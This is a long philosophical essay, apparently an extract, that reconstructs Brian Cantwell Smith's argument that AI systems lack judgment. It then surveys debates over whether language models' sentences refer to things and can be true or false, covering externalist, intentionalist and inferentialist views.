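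The other kind is judgment, which he defined as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, and he thought a person could be both while caring a great deal. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, report several of his conditions for judgment, and Mitchell quotes others. Five of these conditions are relevant to truth.

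A woman waiting for a train, with a phone app that shows where it is, would normally meet all five. Her thought is directed at the train, not at the dot on the screen. She can tell the two apart, so she knows the dot could reach the station before the train does. She can also tell the actual from the possible and the impossible. She knows the train is on time but could have been late, and that it can't be in two stations at once, so if the app shows it in both, she concludes that the app is wrong. Haugeland's chess players use forbidden results in the same way. It matters to the woman whether the app is right. She also takes herself to be a knower, someone who has a view about where the train is and may have got it wrong.

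Smith wrote that there must be right and wrong for the system, and that "that difference must matter, to it". This requirement goes beyond practical stakes, such as missing a meeting. He also held that nobody can take an object to be an object without taking themselves to be a knower. Together, these requirements amount to Haugeland's existential commitment. Smith saw nothing like it in deep learning or in any other approach proposed at the time.

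### The argument as premises

Smith doesn't lay out his case as a proof. What follows is a reconstruction of the part that concerns truth.

1. A system grasps truth only if it can take an object as an object, meaning as something that is the way it is however anyone represents it.
2. It can take an object as an object only if it can tell the object from representations of it, including descriptions that the object happens to satisfy.
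3. It can tell them apart only if there is a right and a wrong for the system itself, which the object decides.
4. There is a right and a wrong for the system itself only if the difference matters to it.
5. The difference can matter only to a system that takes itself to be a knower with something at stake.
6. No existing AI system has anything at stake or takes itself to be a knower.
7. Therefore, no existing AI system grasps truth.

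The first two premises come close to defining a grasp of truth, and the USB example supports the second. Premise 3 relies on the adding machine example. If the only standard of correctness belongs to the users, then the users, not the machine, distinguish the correct sum from what the machine wrote.

Premise 4 is the weakest. In the passages Mitchell quotes, Smith says that a system must not only distinguish right from wrong but also care about the difference. Those passages don't derive the second requirement from anything, and some people seem able to tell right from wrong without caring. For example, a bored proofreader who checks captions against photographs might have no interest in whether the captions are true, and would let the errors through if nobody paid her to catch them. She could still see that the caption "Lyon" is wrong under a picture of Paris.

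Smith could reply that she cares about her wages, or that she learned to recognise mistakes as a child who did care about getting things right. Both may be true, but they show at most that caring helps people acquire the ability and gives them a reason to use it. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that nothing could have the ability without caring.

Smith could offer a better defence, which is that a standard belongs to a system only when breaching it is a failure for that system, and that caring makes it a failure. The adding machine's errors are errors by our standard, because we care about sums and it doesn't. The proofreader, by contrast, knows what it would be for the caption to be wrong, whether or not anyone asks her. Some philosophers think a state's function can make a breach the system's own failure without any caring, as a heart can malfunction in an animal that cares about nothing.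 If they are right, premise 4 is false.

The argument's strength also depends on what "mattering" means. If it means that a system reliably works at being right by checking its claims, noticing conflicts, and giving up claims that fail, premise 4 is quite plausible. But premise 6 then becomes an empirical claim that a future machine, and perhaps a current one, could falsify. If mattering instead requires felt concern or a life that can go badly, premise 6 is easier to believe, but the argument needs a separate reason to think that a system without feelings couldn't tell a train from a dot on a screen. Smith's vocabulary of care and commitment makes it easy to move from the first sense to the second without noticing.

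Premise 5 raises a problem that Davidson's view also raises. Small children look for lost toys and seem surprised when a box turns out to be empty, but they probably don't take themselves to be knowers. Smith can accept that they don't fully grasp truth, since he regards judgment as an achievement, but it would be harder to accept that nothing is right or wrong for them.

### Extending the case to language models

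The book appeared before the boom in generative AI, so it criticized systems that classify images and similar data. Smith lived to see ChatGPT, and *In Memoriam* reports that he acknowledged the startling results of large language models but maintained that judgment comes from a relationship to the world that machines don't have. It also quotes his friend Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, who "completely disagreed" with him about the nature of intelligence. Hinton thinks chatbots understand what they are saying in the same way people do.

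The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that, at an event in Smith's honour in February 2026, the consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere said he saw language models as fulfilling Smith's critique rather than outrunning it. In an interview in the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him* (2018), Smith had warned against confusing what systems can authentically do with what they can superficially mimic. He would have expected a very powerful reckoning system to produce fluent conversation without commitment. But Hinton would expect fluent conversation from a system that understood, so the fluency doesn't favour either view.

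Mitchell applies the book most fully to language models. Besides the point about the silver platter, she argues that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. She says this is her view and doesn't offer a test for it. She also doesn't give enough support for the step from having no stakes to having no beliefs, which assumes that only a creature with something to lose can have states that count as defective when they are false.

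Mitchell makes a separate point about novelty, using a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He passes rooms full of labelled exhibits, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell thinks that AI systems still can't deal reliably with "everything else". She may be right, but reliability comes in degrees and developers can improve it. A system could become very good at handling new situations without caring about anything, and a person who cares a great deal can handle them badly. How a system handles novelty is therefore much better evidence of how well it registers the world than of whether it is committed to the world.

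The linguists Giannakidou and Mari reach Smith's conclusion by a different argument. They begin with the idea that to say "It is raining" sincerely, a person must have judged that it is true, which they call forming a veridicality judgment. If she says "It must be raining", she commits herself less, and if she says "It might be raining", she only allows that it is possible. Her choice of words reveals what evidence she has. Someone watching the rain through a window doesn't say "It must be raining", because she can see that it is.

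They argue that such judgments draw on two sources. Exogenous evidence is tied to reality and includes what a speaker has seen, what reliable people have told her, and what she can infer from wet streets. Endogenous evidence comes from within and includes her preferences, private beliefs and prejudices. They write the resulting degree of commitment to a claim p as

μ(p | C ∩ B)

where C is the content that reaches her from outside and B is the set of her own beliefs and preferences. A value close to 1 means that she treats the content as reliable. Two people can read the same linked article and come away with different values, because they differ in B.

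They say ChatGPT has C but lacks B. They think a worse problem is that it has no reference to the world, where one checks whether a claim is true. It can require its sentences to be consistent, but the only notion of truth it could have is that "truth is what most commonly occurs in the data". They conclude that it can't know, believe or lie, since each requires a concept of truth.

A model's lack of preferences (B) supports this argument less than it seems to. Giannakidou and Mari themselves say that a speaker's preferences are largely irrelevant to plain factual claims. Someone who hates Russian novels and wishes that Ariadne hadn't read *War and Peace* will still report truthfully that she has. Preferences matter for opinions, such as whether the novel is a masterpiece. If they don't affect plain factual claims, a model's lack of them can't explain why it would be unable to judge those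 claims.

Giannakidou and Mari's account of human evidence causes trouble for the remaining claim, about reference to the world. They count a report from a reliable source as a good reason to commit to a claim. Much of what anyone knows about history or distant countries comes from such reports, and a language model has an enormous number of them. They can answer that a person is able to check a claim directly when it matters, for instance by looking out of the window. A base model can't do this, but many current systems can run a search or take in a photograph. To argue that such a system still isn't checking anything, Giannakidou and Mari would need both Smith's argument that causal contact isn't enough and his demand for commitment. They do appeal to him at this point, so the weakness of premise 4 is also a weakness in their case.

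Their remark about what most commonly occurs in the data fairly describes a base model's training objective, but it doesn't settle what a trained model's internal states track.

### Objections to Smith

People often fall short of judgment. Hauser wishes that Smith had said more about this, and points out that racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in algorithms. Smith acknowledged in the 2018 interview that not everybody who does a task now does it to a high standard, and gave driving as an example. His reply is that judgment is an ideal, "the standard to which human thinking should aspire". We can blame a bigot for ignoring what is in front of him, but not a calculator for a wrong digit, because the bigot was capable of seeing what he ignored.

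The reply is fair, but the objection exposes a problem with the standard itself. Keer notices that "judgment" covers both the ability to take objects as objects and something like wisdom or virtue, and she finds it hard to see how the two fit together. They should be kept separate when the question is about truth. A cruel, irresponsible person can know that her victim is in pain and that her own denials are false. She grasps truth but lacks judgment in Smith's full sense. So showing that a language model lacks wisdom or ethical commitment wouldn't show that it has no notion of truth.

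Another objection is that Smith never argues against rival accounts of intelligence. If we define intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a machine might qualify without being committed to anything. People once admired mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, then thought less of it when machines could do it too. A critic may suspect that Smith is changing the standard again, and requires commitment because machines lack it.

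Smith can largely avoid this dispute by giving up the word "intelligence". Even if intelligence is just problem solving and some machines have plenty of it, those machines might still be unable to distinguish a stick from a description of one, which would matter to anyone who relies on them to report facts. He still has to answer rival accounts of truth-governed states, such as the proposal that function sets the standard, because they challenge premise 4 directly.

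Hauser raises the further difficulty that AI systems increasingly produce parts of the social world, such as credit scores, so deferring to the world can mean deferring to an algorithm's output. Once an agency gives a borrower a score of 580, that score is a fact about her, and a bank that asks for it has to accept the number. But the score is also supposed to indicate whether she will repay, and issuing it doesn't make her more or less honest. Smith's distinction still holds if one separates the question of what her score is from the question of whether she will repay. This can be hard in practice, since a low score may raise her interest rate and so help cause the default it predicted.

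The most damaging objection is that Smith specifies no mechanism. Keer can't tell which passages sketch something definite and which are placeholders for a future theory. The writer David Chapman, commenting on her review without having read the book, guessed that Smith's main point was that real directedness requires "actually caring about the world", but nobody clearly understands what that could mean. Chapman thought this was correct and important, and that there might not be much more to say.

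Smith can reasonably name a requirement without explaining how to build something that meets it. People knew that fire needed air long before they knew about oxygen, but they could test this by putting a candle under a jar and watching it go out. Without some account of what caring is, there is no comparable test for whether a system cares, and premise 6 rests on the impression that machines obviously don't.

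*The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (Ishita, 2026) offers one account of what stakes might be. A system has what Ishita calls ontic grounding when direct causal contact with its environment constrains its internal states, so that errors have consequences for its survival or goals. Her example is a bacterium following a trail of sugar, which may die if it mistakes poison for food. She argues that a language model that invents a fact faces nothing comparable, since the worst that follows is an adjustment to its parameters. She allows that a machine could have ontic grounding.

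Ishita's condition is at least definite enough to apply, but it gives odd results. A robot vacuum cleaner is in causal contact with the room, and if it misjudges the distance to its charger, it runs out of power and fails in its goal of cleaning the floor. It therefore seems to meet the condition, but few people would say that it cares whether it was right about the charger.

A stake in staying alive also doesn't guarantee a stake in being right, which is what Smith was asking for. A mouse's life depends on how it represents shadows, but a mouse that bolts from every shadow may live longer than one that waits to be sure, even though it is wrong most of the time. Deference to the world is easier to study, because an experimenter can arrange for the world to contradict a system and see whether the system revises its representation.

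## Whether a model's sentences can be true or false at all

A sentence needs much less to be true than Haugeland and Smith require of a thinker. It has to say something, and things have to be as it says. Some philosophers and linguists deny that a language model's sentences say anything. On their view, a model's answer "The capital of France is Paris" is neither true nor false until a reader gives it a meaning. The dispute is only about whether the output can be true or false, and it depends mostly on reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. If "Paris" in the model's answer doesn't stand for Paris, the answer can't be a true or false statement about the city.

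### The octopus

In 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on land exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a superintelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never been on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it could take over one side of the conversation, using "coconut" exactly as the two people do. They conclude, as Koch reports in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, that the octopus still doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the word with anything in the world. If a coconut drifted past, it wouldn't know that the messages had been about such things. Koch rejects this conclusion.

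Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and the training text contains only the expressions.

The example makes a good case that the octopus lacks knowledge, but it is less clear that its messages lack truth. If the octopus sends "Coconuts grow on trees", the person at the other end may learn something true from it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a model can't learn the relation between words and things from form alone, which is a separate question from whether the model's words refer to things.

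### What a learner can recover from assertions

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what computer programs do by reading source code without running any of it. Critics replied that code contains clues, because programmers write tests that they usually expect to pass, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 just after a line that sets x to 3. Ordinary text contains similar clues, to the extent that people try to say true things. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues.

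They gave the learner far more help than any real collection of text would. It can pick any two expressions, e and e′, and any surrounding text κ, and ask whether the two have the same value there. The answer is always correct:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to build a representation of each expression from these answers. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then be able to tell from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

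The learner can always succeed if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In whole-number arithmetic, for example, a learner given "2+2" goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+2". It stops at the first match, "4", and records its position in the list. For "3+1" it stops at the same place, so the two expressions get the same representation. The learner can sort every expression correctly this way, but it learns only which expressions are equal, not that 4 is the number of legs on a horse.

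Variables and pronouns aren't transparent, because their values depend on context. To show what can go wrong, Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages from a tiny program that checks whether a number n is less than M. M is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one of them it is infinite. The learner isn't told which language it is learning, and has to work out when the check's result equals "True".

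Suppose the program queries many values of n, up to 1,000, and the answer is always that the two are equal. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. When n is 5,000, the check gives "True" if M is infinite and "False" if M is 1,001. Querying larger numbers doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number queried. No program can solve this problem for the whole family with a finite number of queries, so emulation is uncomputable.

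The paper does not claim to prove anything about natural languages, though Merrill and colleagues expect them to be harder than code. The result is also weaker evidence against language models than it may seem. It allows no mistakes, so a learner that was right for every n up to a trillion but wrong on a later one would still count as failing. The difficulty has little to do with the difference between text and the world, because no finite amount of reading or observation rules out every alternative. Someone who could run the programs herself but had to stop at n = 1,000 would have the same problem, and a learner that could ask one more question when 5,000 came up would get it right.

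### Symbols without indices

Sceptics can also argue from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between symbols, which stand for things by convention, and indices, which have a direct tie to a particular thing. The word "coconut" is a symbol. A weathervane is an index of the wind, because the wind turns it, and a pointing finger is an index of whatever it points at. Words such as "this", "here" and "I" work partly as indices, since nobody can tell what they refer to without knowing who is speaking and where. Peirce thought that general symbols can't state a fact about a particular thing unless an index shows which thing it is.

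When the message "This one is ripe" comes down the cable, the octopus receives the words but has no access to the coconut they describe. A training collection contains an enormous number of such words, without the situations in which people used them. A sceptic can conclude that the text describes a pattern that would fit many possible worlds, and that nothing ties it to ours.

Many current systems do receive some indices, such as photographs and the time of day. These help a model refer to things with "today", or with "this one" when a user sends a picture, but not with "Julius Caesar", since there are no photographs of him. People can't point at Caesar either, so a reply to the sceptic has to explain how anyone's words refer to him.

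### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Their main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Understood that way, her sentence is true, but most people would judge that what Sita said is false. Her intention therefore seems to determine what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

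Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds well beyond ambiguous words. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. More fundamentally, marks on paper mean nothing by themselves, and there are infinitely many possible languages in which the same marks would mean different things. They have their English meaning only if the speaker intends to follow English conventions. This intention needn't be conscious. A child who has never heard of linguistic conventions can have it, as long as her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

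They give several reasons to think that a model can't have even an implicit intention of this kind. The tokens it processes often don't match units of meaning. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. It is trained only to predict the next token. The word "bat" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.

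This last reason is correct only about the first step of processing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer combines the numbers for a word with those for the words before it. By the later layers, the model's state at "bat" after a question about flying mammals differs from its state at "bat" in a cricket report. If Sita's intention is just a matter of one concept rather than the other leading her to say the word, a model may contain something that plays part of the same role. It may not count as an intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't rule it out on the grounds that the model treats the two kinds of bat alike.

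Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why people learn so much from sentences that they think mean nothing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. On their account, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it and chooses the interpretation most likely to teach her something. They call the result "ersatz meaning".

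This explains the learning, but it has a drawback. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy consider a model that writes a partly inaccurate biography of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If "Peano" in the biography refers to nobody, the inaccuracies count as errors only under some reader's interpretation. They worry that this would shift too much of the responsibility for truth onto users, just when the public needs to hold such texts to a standard of accuracy.

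### Luke, Peano and the ant

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), imagined an ant crawling across some sand and leaving a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anything. Putnam held that the line doesn't depict Churchill, although a passer-by could use it to depict him. He argued that resemblance isn't enough for representation, and that the line wouldn't represent Churchill even if it spelled out his name.

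Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is like the ant. In their version, ants at a picnic happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke got the mistake from a very short article and knows nothing else about Peano. His message is still about Peano, and it is clearly false. If a name stood for whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would stand for Gödel and his message would be true.

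Luke's word must therefore refer to Peano in some other way, and Mandelkern and Linzen say it does so through its history. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who described how a name passes from speaker to speaker after someone first gives it to a person. A later speaker can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about him. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. A man who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech. Philosophers call this family of views semantic externalism, because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

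Suppose that a model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same false sentence. People had long used the marks in its input to talk about Peano. The model can't inspect that history, but neither can Luke. The history is the main difference between the model and the ant. The ant might have left exactly the same line if Churchill had never lived, whereas the model would have had no such name to repeat if Peano had never lived, because nobody would have written about him. In Peirce's terms, the name in the training text is still partly an index, because Peano himself is one of the reasons it is there.

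Causal dependence can't be the whole explanation, though. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, most effects don't represent their causes. Rain causes a puddle, for example, but the puddle isn't a true or false claim about the rain.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they think a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to say it doesn't belong. They support this with the case of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to send sensible messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. This is a strong reply to the octopus argument, because Izzy is as isolated as the octopus. But it doesn't answer Hattiangadi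 and Schoubye, who can reply that Izzy has intentions because he is human.

### What keeps the chain intact

Kripke himself said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain of use. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to go along with one's community might be enough, and leave open whether a model can have one.

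Koch tries to explain how a model can refer to someone by name without intending to use the name as others have. He assumes that models have no mental states at all, which makes his task harder. In his example, Martha has been cut off in the South Pacific for so long that she has never heard of Barack Obama. The first thing she hears about him is a conspiracy theorist's claim that he wasn't born in the United States. Even so, she can then ask who Obama is or repeat the falsehood about him. Martha's intention keeps her use of the name in line with earlier uses. Koch argues that a model's design does this for the model, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them.

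*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* contains an objection to this, which compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy. Someone could do that without caring what Kant meant by his sentences, so the count wouldn't connect her with anything he was talking about. The comparison is only partly fair, because we can learn almost nothing about a book's subject from how often "and" occurs in it, whereas what a model writes about Peano depends closely on what people have written about him. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence because the model learned to produce such descriptions from text.

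The essay proposes instead that the designers' intentions supply the reference. A thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3°F can state a truth without intending anything, because its makers designed it to report the temperature. Developers similarly design chatbots to give true and relevant answers. This proposal works well for names that many people share. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email address, and their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel". The name refers to the one whose account prompted the message, even if no employee was thinking of either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye had objected that if a famous boxer is the main source of the name "Muhammad" in the training data, a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. In a bank's system, the customer's record and the purpose of the message would determine who was meant.

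But designers with different intentions can build identical models. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine one team that builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another that builds the same model as a chatbot. If the designers' intentions supplied the meaning, only the second team's model would produce meaningful text, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

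### Copies, new sentences and new names

Lederman and Mahowald start with a photocopier, which nobody thinks has intentions. A loose page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into the faulty machine, which copies it by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it is causally linked to the word the biographer wrote. They call this derivative meaning, since the copier passes on the biographer's meaning and adds none of its own.

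Language models mostly write new sentences, so inheriting the meanings of single words isn't enough to make those sentences true or false. A program that picked words at random from a collection of text might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would keep its meaning but the string as a whole would have none, since only luck put the words together. They contrast this with a program that takes a real sentence and replaces the names in it, which might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Because this program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence, the new one has a meaning and is false, even if nobody has thought it before.

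On their account, language models preserve intelligibility. A model trained on text people can understand produces text people can understand, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The words and the way they are combined both come from human writers, so a new sentence can have a derivative meaning. The sentence may still be false, as intelligible text often is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but gives the words very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and produce the same output as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility.

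A photocopier would also fail this test, because it would make the same marks from a page of English* as from an identical page of English. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The copy of the English* page would mean what the original meant in English*. If the same goes for models, two of them could produce identical strings with different meanings because their training texts had different histories, which is what an externalist would expect. A better reply for Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be that a model puts together a sentence no author intended, whereas a photocopier preserves an author's whole sentence. This difference matters most when the model's words have no history of their own.

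Lederman and Mahowald looked for cases of this kind. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Assuming nobody in the training data had called him that, the name can't have inherited its reference. They also describe a purer case, in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names parts that didn't exist until it drew them, and then describes the picture using those names.

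Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could explain how a new name in a model's output refers to someone, and they find problems with each candidate. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), give human feedback a central role, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such feedback could do the task about as well. The user might intend the name to stand for whoever fits the description, but a random process could generate the same prompt, and the name would seem to refer just as well. If readers' interpretations were enough to give words meaning, too many things would have meaning. A frog might evolve a croak that sounded like "rain" and make it only on nights before wet days. English speakers could use the croak to forecast the weather, but the frog wouldn't have said anything about rain.

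Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these cases are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of their own. Their conclusion depends on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them.

There may be a less dramatic explanation. Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name by describing its bearer, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do this too. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" would inherit their reference from human writers in the usual way, and the new name would refer to whoever fitted the description. But Marion Starlight is a poor example, because the description fits more than one man. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. A novelist who had written the same lines could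 tell us which of them she had in mind. If nothing in the model determines which man the name refers to, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about "Marion Starlight", even if they are wrong about "Robespierre".

### Whether words refer or only people do

Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist argument for names such as "Peano" and for some kind terms, such as "water", but think most of language works differently. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that somebody once named. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and what "us" refers to depends on whom she has in mind, but a model has no location in the relevant sense and has nobody in mind. They direct these objections at Lederman and Mahowald as well as at Mandelkern and Linzen.

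The objection about "here" repeats Peirce's point about indices, and it is a real limitation. Still, such words don't always need a speaker on the spot. A park map marked "You are here" gives the right location until someone moves it to another gate. A chatbot with access to a clock can likewise write a true sentence containing "today". The word "democracy" is a problem for Kripke's chains but not obviously for derivative meaning. A photocopy of an essay on democracy passes on whatever the author meant by the word, however the word came to have that meaning.

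Baggio and Murphy object more radically that words don't refer at all, and that only people do, by using words. Luke's message and the ants' trail present a reader with the same marks, and Baggio and Murphy locate the difference in the reader, who suspects an intention behind one and not the other. But if she mistook Luke's message for a glitch in her phone, he would still have told her something false about Peano. So the difference must lie at least partly in how the words came about.

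Baggio and Murphy also want people to be able to check what models write. They tentatively suggest that the character a model plays, such as a helpful assistant, is a member of our linguistic community, but the model itself is not. On this view, when the assistant summarises some physics articles, we should take "electron" in its summary to refer to electrons. They therefore concede much of what the externalists wanted, at least for deciding whether the summary is true.

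Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, maps the existing positions. They differ over whether bare models have semantics or only chatbots trained on feedback, whether that semantics is inferential (about relations among sentences) or referential, and whether internal or external causes account for reference. Søgaard has found defenders for only five of the sixteen combinations these choices allow. He prefers a sixth, which includes both kinds of semantics and both kinds of cause. The examples suggest that some mixture is right, because what "Peano" refers to seems to depend mainly on the word's history, while what Sita said about the bat depended on what was in her head.

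### A true sentence from a parrot

If the externalists are right, at least about ordinary names and sentences, then a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has written something true, and one that writes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has written something false, however readers interpret these sentences. This matters because it means that a model's mistakes are about Paris or the wall itself.

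Suppose an owner has taught a parrot to say "Paris is the capital of France". Grindrod (2024) observes that a parrot trained to reproduce the sounds of a sentence hasn't meaningfully used the sentence, and that seems right. The parrot isn't telling anyone about France. But on the derivative view its words can still be true, just as a recording of the owner saying them would be.

A library may have a travel brochure that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and an astronomy textbook that says it isn't. Externalism explains how both books can be about the same wall, so that one is right and the other wrong. A library contains far more truths than a parrot does, but externalism doesn't show that either one grasps truth.

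## Whether consistency among sentences is enough for truth

A base model's training text gives it relations among sentences and no other access to what the sentences are about. It is in much the same position as a reader locked in a library, who can't look at the Great Wall but can compare the books. If a travel brochure contradicts an astronomy textbook, at least one of them is wrong, and if a hundred other books fit with the textbook, she has some reason to believe it. Some philosophers think relations among sentences are enough for meaning, and a few think they are enough for truth as well.

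### Meaning as a role in reasoning

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees red things. Both respond reliably to the colour, but only the person treats "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" and implying "That's coloured". Brandom thinks that having the concept of red consists in treating the sentence this way. His view, inferentialism, is that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it excludes.

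Most of the inferences Brandom has in mind aren't matters of formal logic. For example, if Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, then Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh, and if there is lightning now, there will be thunder soon. Brandom follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in holding that the second inference is good as it stands, without the premise a logician might add, "If there is lightning, thunder will follow." On their view, accepting the inference is part of understanding the word "lightning".

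Philosophers usually explain good inference in terms of truth, as inference that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons*, reverses this. He starts with people who treat some steps in an argument as good and others as bad, and explains talk about truth as talk about what the good steps preserve. Someone who says that Leo is a lion has committed herself to the claim that Leo is a mammal, and others may ask what entitles her to say that he is a lion. Brandom (2018) says that understanding her means knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

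This helps the case for language models, because their training text contains an enormous number of such steps. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill make the related argument that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and that models probably capture important aspects of meaning this way. Reference can't be all there is to meaning, since people understand "unicorn" although there are no unicorns. Piantadosi and Hill add that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings, because its design, training data and objective don't show this.

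Inferentialism explains why a model can do so much with text alone. But you can know that a ball can't be both red all over and green all over without knowing which colour it is. Brandom accepts that knowing how to use "red" involves being able to respond to red things when they are present, as well as making inferences from other sentences.

### Whether "red" needs red things

That concession would exclude a model that has never seen anything red. In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) argues that inferentialists shouldn't make it. He distinguishes strong inferentialism, which includes rules leading from perception to sentences, from hyper-inferentialism, which includes only rules leading from sentences to other sentences. A strong inferentialist might have the rule that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "The ball is red." Simonelli objects that this is circular,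 because the rule relies on the meaning of "red" to describe what the person sees, and the theory is supposed to explain that meaning.

Simonelli's alternative is to account for perception using sentences about people who perceive. From "The ball is in front of Anna", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", one may infer "Anna sees that the ball is red." Text contains many inferences like this. If he is right, a model trained only on text could in principle learn the whole meaning of "red", which makes hyper-inferentialism the version of the theory most favourable to a base model.

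Even so, consistency doesn't give the model a way to find out what is true. The inference about Anna takes "The ball is red" as a premise. If we replace "red" with "green" throughout, the sentences are just as consistent. To find out which color the ball is, someone has to look at it or hear from someone who has.

### Consensus and rainbow-coloured apples

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models. They argue that models learn inferences such as "It's an apple, so it's a fruit" from patterns of use, without built-in rules of logic. They also stress that a text-only model is connected to the world only through the people who supply its training text, feedback and conversations. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to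 believe it.

Arai and Tsugawa conclude that correspondence with the facts is the wrong standard for a chatbot. They propose a consensus theory, in which the practice that models share with people determines what counts as correct. When human raters mark an answer down, they sanction the model roughly as a community corrects a speaker.

Their own example is a strong reason to reject the proposal. Editing the training data wouldn't change the colour of any apples, so the model would be wrong about them. If the raters had also read only the edited texts, everyone in the practice would agree that apples are rainbow-coloured, and the claim would be correct under the consensus theory. Haugeland thought any account of objectivity must handle this case, in which everybody is wrong together. Arai and Tsugawa also point out that models can now rate one another's answers without people, which makes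 it easy to imagine a group of models whose answers agree perfectly but describe apples that don't exist.

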